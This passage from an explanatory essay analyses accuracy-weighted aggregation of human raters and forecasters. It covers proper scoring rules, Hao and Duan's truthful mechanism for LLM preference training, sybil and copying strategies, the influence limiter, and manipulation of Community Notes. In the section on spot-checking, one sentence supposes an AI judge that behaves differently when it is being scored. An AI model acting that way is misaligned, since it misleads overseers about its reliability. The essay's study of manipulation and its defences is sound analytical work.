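| Weighted-Score Update | 0.500 | 41.67% | 30.56% | 36.11% |
| Weighted-Score Update | 0.533 | 42.02% | 30.18% | 36.10% |

The rule also makes the rater with two options honest, because picking the likelier answer minimises his expected number of mistakes.

With K experts, T questions and η = √(ln K / T), the regret is at most 2√(T ln K). The proof, like the one for the market rule, uses the fact that the best expert's share can't exceed 1. With 100 experts and 1,000 questions, the bound is 136, or 0.14 per question. That is a weak guarantee, since always answering 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.25 per question. After 100,000 questions, the bound is 0.014 per question. If experts are honest anyway, a standard exponential update can keep regret, measured in squared error, within a fixed multiple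 of ln K, however many questions there are.

Freeman and colleagues tested the new rule on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, with 267 games in each of two seasons. The new rule did about as well as the simple update, and the exponential update did better than both. Every rule received the same forecasts, so the test measures how much performance is lost by using the new rule, but not how much more honest forecasters would be under it.

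### Raters who plan ahead, and the price of exact honesty

The proof covers an expert who cares only about his share of the weight after the next question. Freeman and colleagues give a two-question example in which an expert who looks further ahead can gain by misreporting. He believes the probability is 0.7 on the first question and 0.6 on the second, where his only rival will report 0. Experts with about half the weight have the most to gain on the second question, so he wants to avoid a large change in his weight on the first. With η = 0.5, reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7 gains him about one millionth of the total weight.

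A rule called ELF-X removes even this incentive. It holds a lottery on each question, in which more accurate experts have better odds, and then follows the expert who has won the most lotteries. Freeman and colleagues couldn't prove that its regret per question goes to zero, and on the football forecasts it did worse than the simpler Weighted-Score Update. They recommend Weighted-Score Update even for experts who plan ahead.

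Regret can be much lower if experts only have to be approximately honest. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) summarises a 2021 result by Rafael Frongillo and colleagues about a standard exponential update with K experts and T rounds. Even experts who care about all future rounds have no reason to move their reports away from their beliefs by more than a distance proportional to 1/√T, and regret grows only in proportion to √(T ln K). Sadeghi and Fazel extend the idea to an organiser who picks a panel of several experts each round. Their method adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the experts with the lowest noisy totals. Their guarantee of approximate honesty covers Laplace noise but not ordinary Gaussian noise.

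Ensuring exact honesty adds more regret when the organiser asks only one expert per question, as OpenAI did for most InstructGPT comparisons. Freeman and colleagues' rule for this case has regret of at most order T^(2/3), whereas rules for honest experts achieve √T. Over a million questions, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. In *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) prove that the rule's regret does reach order T^(2/3) in the worst case, so a better proof could not lower the bound. They leave open whether another exactly truthful rule could do better.

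Absolute error and the market rule give raters a strong incentive to shade their forecasts, but an organiser who uses squared error and a small η has little to worry about, because raters can then gain very little by shading.

### A mechanism for preference training

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply these ideas to the training of language models. In each round, N raters see a batch of comparisons and state the probability that the first response is better. The system trains on the weighted average, later learns which response customers really preferred, and updates each rater's weight, which starts at 1:

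new w_i = w_i × (1 − α × rater i's average squared error on the batch)

They set α to ⅔√(2 ln N / T) and prove that raters who want to maximise their total weight over T rounds should report honestly. Regret is then at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With five raters and 500 rounds, α is 0.053 and regret is at most 60, or 0.12 per round. Under equal weighting, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the best rater never gains influence.

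The guarantee assumes that raters value their absolute weight. But the training label divides by the total weight, so a rater's influence on the label is his share of that total. The update is the simple one from Freeman and colleagues' example, and raters have the same incentive to misreport. The incentive is small at the recommended α, which is 0.044 with three raters and 500 rounds. The expert who should report 0.533 would then report about 0.504. Weighted-Score Update would remove the problem with almost no downside, so the assumption is wrong but does little harm.

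The assumption that true preferences become known is much harder to defend. Customers usually see only one of the two responses, and they may disagree about which is better. If the system did learn which response most of them preferred, a rater with unusual tastes would gain weight by predicting the majority's choice instead of stating his own. That suits a developer who wants to know what is popular, but it silences minorities, as described earlier.

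The extended version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), avoids the difficulty by instead asking raters to judge statements about the physical world, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is in use. Sensors or network records later supply the answer. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks can't be verified this way. The new guarantee therefore doesn't cover most preference data.

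The 2026 paper allows for errors in the verified answers. If a verified answer is wrong with probability ε, a rater's best report moves by at most ε, and the average regret rises by at most 2ε per round. Suppose ε is 10% and a rater is 90% sure that a road is congested. He expects the road to be recorded as congested 82% of the time, so his best report is 0.82. This result requires the errors to be independent of the raters' reports. If customers and raters both like long responses, the mechanism will reward raters for that bias.

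In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one gained over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the system asked only one rater per round, the most accurate rater's share reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan prove regret of order √T for this version too, but their proof assumes that raters value their absolute weight, so it doesn't settle Mortazavi and colleagues' question about shares of the total weight.

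They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to detect whether a radio channel was busy. They trained it over 20 rounds of 20,000 examples each, using labels pooled from several receivers' estimates. Their mechanism had the highest "win rate" of the methods they tried, but this measure counts the test questions that fine-tuning corrected and ignores those that the model got wrong only after fine-tuning. The estimates came from radio measurements, so the experiment can't show whether the mechanism would make people honest. The 2024 experiments used simulated raters and randomly generated preferences.

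There is little direct evidence that paid raters misreport to gain influence. Both papers mention weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain, supposedly for influence. But Roughgarden and Schrijvers, whom both papers cite for this, say forecasters do it because people dislike being surprised by rain. The 2026 paper also has a better example, in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work.

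### Cheap ways to build a record

A rater can gain undeserved weight by choosing which questions to answer, without misstating any probability. Under Hao and Duan's update with α = 0.05, suppose one rater answers 100 easy items with an average squared error of 0.02, and an equally good colleague answers 100 hard ones with an average of 0.16. The first finishes with a weight of 0.90 and the second with 0.45. A rater who could skip every item without penalty would keep his starting weight of 1.

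The simplest defence is to assign items at random and require an answer. This is hard with volunteers. In the 2018–19 football contest, only 302 of 15,702 participants forecast every game. Comparing each rater with others on the same items, as Weighted-Score Update does, removes the advantage of choosing easy questions, since everyone does well on them. But raters could still answer only when they expect to beat the average. Their weight would then be reasonable for the questions they choose but too high for any others the organiser gives them.

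Copying is another easy strategy, especially when the organiser estimates accuracy from agreement. Hao and Duan prove that a rater can raise his estimated reliability under the Dawid–Skene method by siding with the majority. Suppose the organiser starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 80% of the time, and four of them choose A. If the fifth also chooses A, the method gives A a probability of 99.9%, so he gets almost full credit. If he chooses B, the method still gives A a probability of 98.5%, so he gets almost no credit, even if he has proof that B is right.

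Scoring raters against known answers doesn't prevent copying if they can see one another's votes. Suppose five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, and a sixth always copies their majority. He will be right 84% of the time, so his log-odds weight will be 1.64, nearly twice anyone else's. When the five split 3 to 2, the majority has a 70% chance of being right, but adding the copier's vote raises the pooled estimate to 92%. Organisers can prevent this by collecting every verdict before revealing any.

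A rater with a bad record can also open a new account. In Hao and Duan's mechanism, weights start at 1 and never rise. With α = 0.053, a rater whose squared error averages 0.2 will have a weight of about 0.005 after 500 rounds, so a new account would give him more than 200 times as much influence. Even an excellent rater, whose squared error averages 0.01, would have a weight of 0.77, which is lower than a newcomer's. The 2026 paper proves that an accurate newcomer soon overtakes a less accurate rater, but it assumes that the newcomer starts with the lower weight.

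Someone who opens enough accounts can get a perfect record on one of them by luck, as in Massari's market with one trader for every sequence of coin tosses. New accounts should therefore start with very little weight, although honest newcomers will then have to wait before they have much influence.

### Spending weight where nobody checks

A rater can misuse even a well-earned record. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time and gives 5,000 verdicts, of which the organiser checks a random 2%. If he deliberately gives false verdicts on 50 items that matter to him, the organiser will check one of them on average, and there is a 36% chance that the organiser will check none.

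His true accuracy over the 5,000 items falls from 90% to 89.1%, which would lower his log-odds weight from 2.20 to 2.10. But the organiser estimates his accuracy from only 100 checks, with a standard error of three percentage points, so a drop this small would look like chance.

To deter a false verdict by punishment alone, the organiser would have to make the penalty at least 50 times the rater's gain. An honest rater with the same record would make about ten mistakes in the 100 checks, and the organiser usually can't tell a mistake from a lie. Heavy penalties would therefore drive away honest raters.

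Checking more of the important items works better. With the same budget of 100 checks, the organiser could check half of the 100 most consequential items and spread the other 50 checks over the remaining 4,900. A false verdict on an important item would then have a 50% chance of being checked instead of 2%. The organiser has to know in advance which items matter, and should choose the items to check after the verdicts are in. If raters can recognise the known-answer items, as they often can with attention checks, they can be careful on those and do as they like on the rest. An AI judge's record is also of little use if the judge behaves differently when it is being scored.

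### The influence limiter

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the *influence limiter* in 2007 to protect recommender systems from people who use fake accounts to promote products. It limits the damage that any number of accounts can do, provided the correct answers eventually become known.

Raters report one after another. Suppose the pool's forecast is q, and the next rater's report would move it to r. The limiter gives each rater a reputation R, which starts close to zero, and moves the forecast only a fraction β of the way, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller:

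new forecast = (1 − β)q + βr

When the answer arrives, the rater gains or loses reputation according to whether his report was an improvement:

new R = R + β × [loss(q) − loss(r)]

For example, suppose a newcomer with R = 0.001 would move a forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, and the event happens. Squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so his reputation rises by 21%, to 0.00121.

A rater's net damage over all scored items can't exceed his starting reputation. The squared error of a mixture of two forecasts is never more than the same mixture of their squared errors, so a bad report can raise the pool's loss by at most β × [loss(r) − loss(q)], which is the reputation the rater loses. His reputation can't fall below zero, because β is never more than his reputation R and the difference in loss is never more than 1. If someone opens 1,000 accounts that each start at 0.001, their total net damage is at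 most 1, the same as turning one perfect forecast into a completely wrong one.

The limiter also blocks most low-effort strategies. A rater gains nothing by repeating the current forecast, and little on an easy item that the pool already has right. One account can't build up another by making errors for it to correct, because the first loses at least as much reputation as the second gains. Honest reporting maximises a rater's expected reputation on the next item, since squared error is a proper score and β is fixed before he reports.

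Starting accounts with little reputation limits the influence of fakes, but it also means that new raters gain influence slowly. A rater who improves the forecast by 0.1 on each scored item needs 73 items to raise his reputation from 0.001 to 1. If he improves it by 0.01, he needs about 700. Starting accounts at one millionth instead of one thousandth would allow for a thousand times as many fakes while only doubling the wait. Raters who report late can also get little credit for good judgment if others have already supplied the same information.

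The bound is weaker when the organiser checks only a random sample of items. If the organiser checks 2% of them, reputation changes on only one item in 50 on average, and the expected damage over all items can be 50 times the starting reputation. The 1,000 accounts could then do 50 units of damage. To bring the damage back to one unit, the organiser would have to start each account at 0.00002. The honest rater who improves forecasts by 0.1 would then need 114 checked items, or about 5,700 verdicts, to reach full influence.

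The bound applies to the total loss, with every item counted equally. A rater who has improved ten unimportant forecasts by 0.1 each can therefore ruin one important forecast completely without making the total loss higher than if he had never taken part. The organiser could multiply the gains and losses on each item by its importance, but would again have to know the importance beforehand.

### Community Notes

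Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, already scores its raters and lets many people take part. Its core model separates a note's helpfulness from its political slant. In the code X published in June 2025, the basic rule was to publish a note if its estimated helpfulness was above 0.4 and its slant was between −0.5 and 0.5. The system also removed a rater's ratings if fewer than two thirds of them matched the status the system had given those notes.

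This record measures agreement with the system's own decisions, which depend on the raters. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some raters are dishonest. They ran the published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings.

In one test, dishonest raters marked down every note they thought helpful enough to publish. The filter removed most of these raters while they made up less than about 10% of all raters. At around 12%, they had enough influence to change the note statuses that the filter used to score them, and the filter stopped working. The system then published none of the helpful notes, even though the dishonest raters had not coordinated.

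In another test, the dishonest raters marked down only the helpful notes that leaned to one side, and rated everything else honestly. When they made up about 20% of raters, the system suppressed all the helpful notes on that side and the other side's notes were unaffected. If raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by their slant, dishonest raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of all raters.

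Raters can easily use this strategy and still meet a two-thirds threshold. A rater who normally matches 90% of statuses can misrate a quarter of the notes he sees and still pass. In the simulation, only about 19% of notes were both helpful enough to publish and on the targeted side. These raters could therefore rate other notes honestly to keep their influence over the ones they wanted to suppress.

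The simulations don't show how easily someone could do this on X. The data behind them included 1.15 million raters, 12% of whom would be about 138,000 people. But notes averaged only about 71 ratings each, so a much smaller group might affect a few chosen notes. Truong and colleagues didn't test that case. The system also missed 30% to 40% of helpful notes when every simulated rater was honest and unpolarised. This was mostly because each note had few ratings, since the system missed only 1.3% in a smaller test where everyone rated every note.

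Requiring support from both political sides doesn't solve the problem either. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that coordinated accounts can make the core model wrongly treat a note as having such support. The analysis leaves out X's and Meta's additional abuse checks, so it doesn't show that the attack would work on either platform.

X has changed its rules since Truong and colleagues' test. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has tightened its rating thresholds and, since late 2025, has run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model's initial evaluation. Publishing on fewer ratings gets corrections out sooner but may give each dishonest rater more influence. The paper adds that contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with, so even honest raters' records come from items they chose.

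Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side. In their simulation, the share published on the targeted side fell from about 20% to 1%. But they found that the system's own estimates of slant can be inaccurate, so X would need an outside way to tell which side a note belongs to. X could also improve raters' records by having independent fact-checkers assess a random sample of notes and scoring raters against those assessments. A dishonest group could then no longer change the standard by voting together, though it could still pass a two-thirds test by being honest about everything else.
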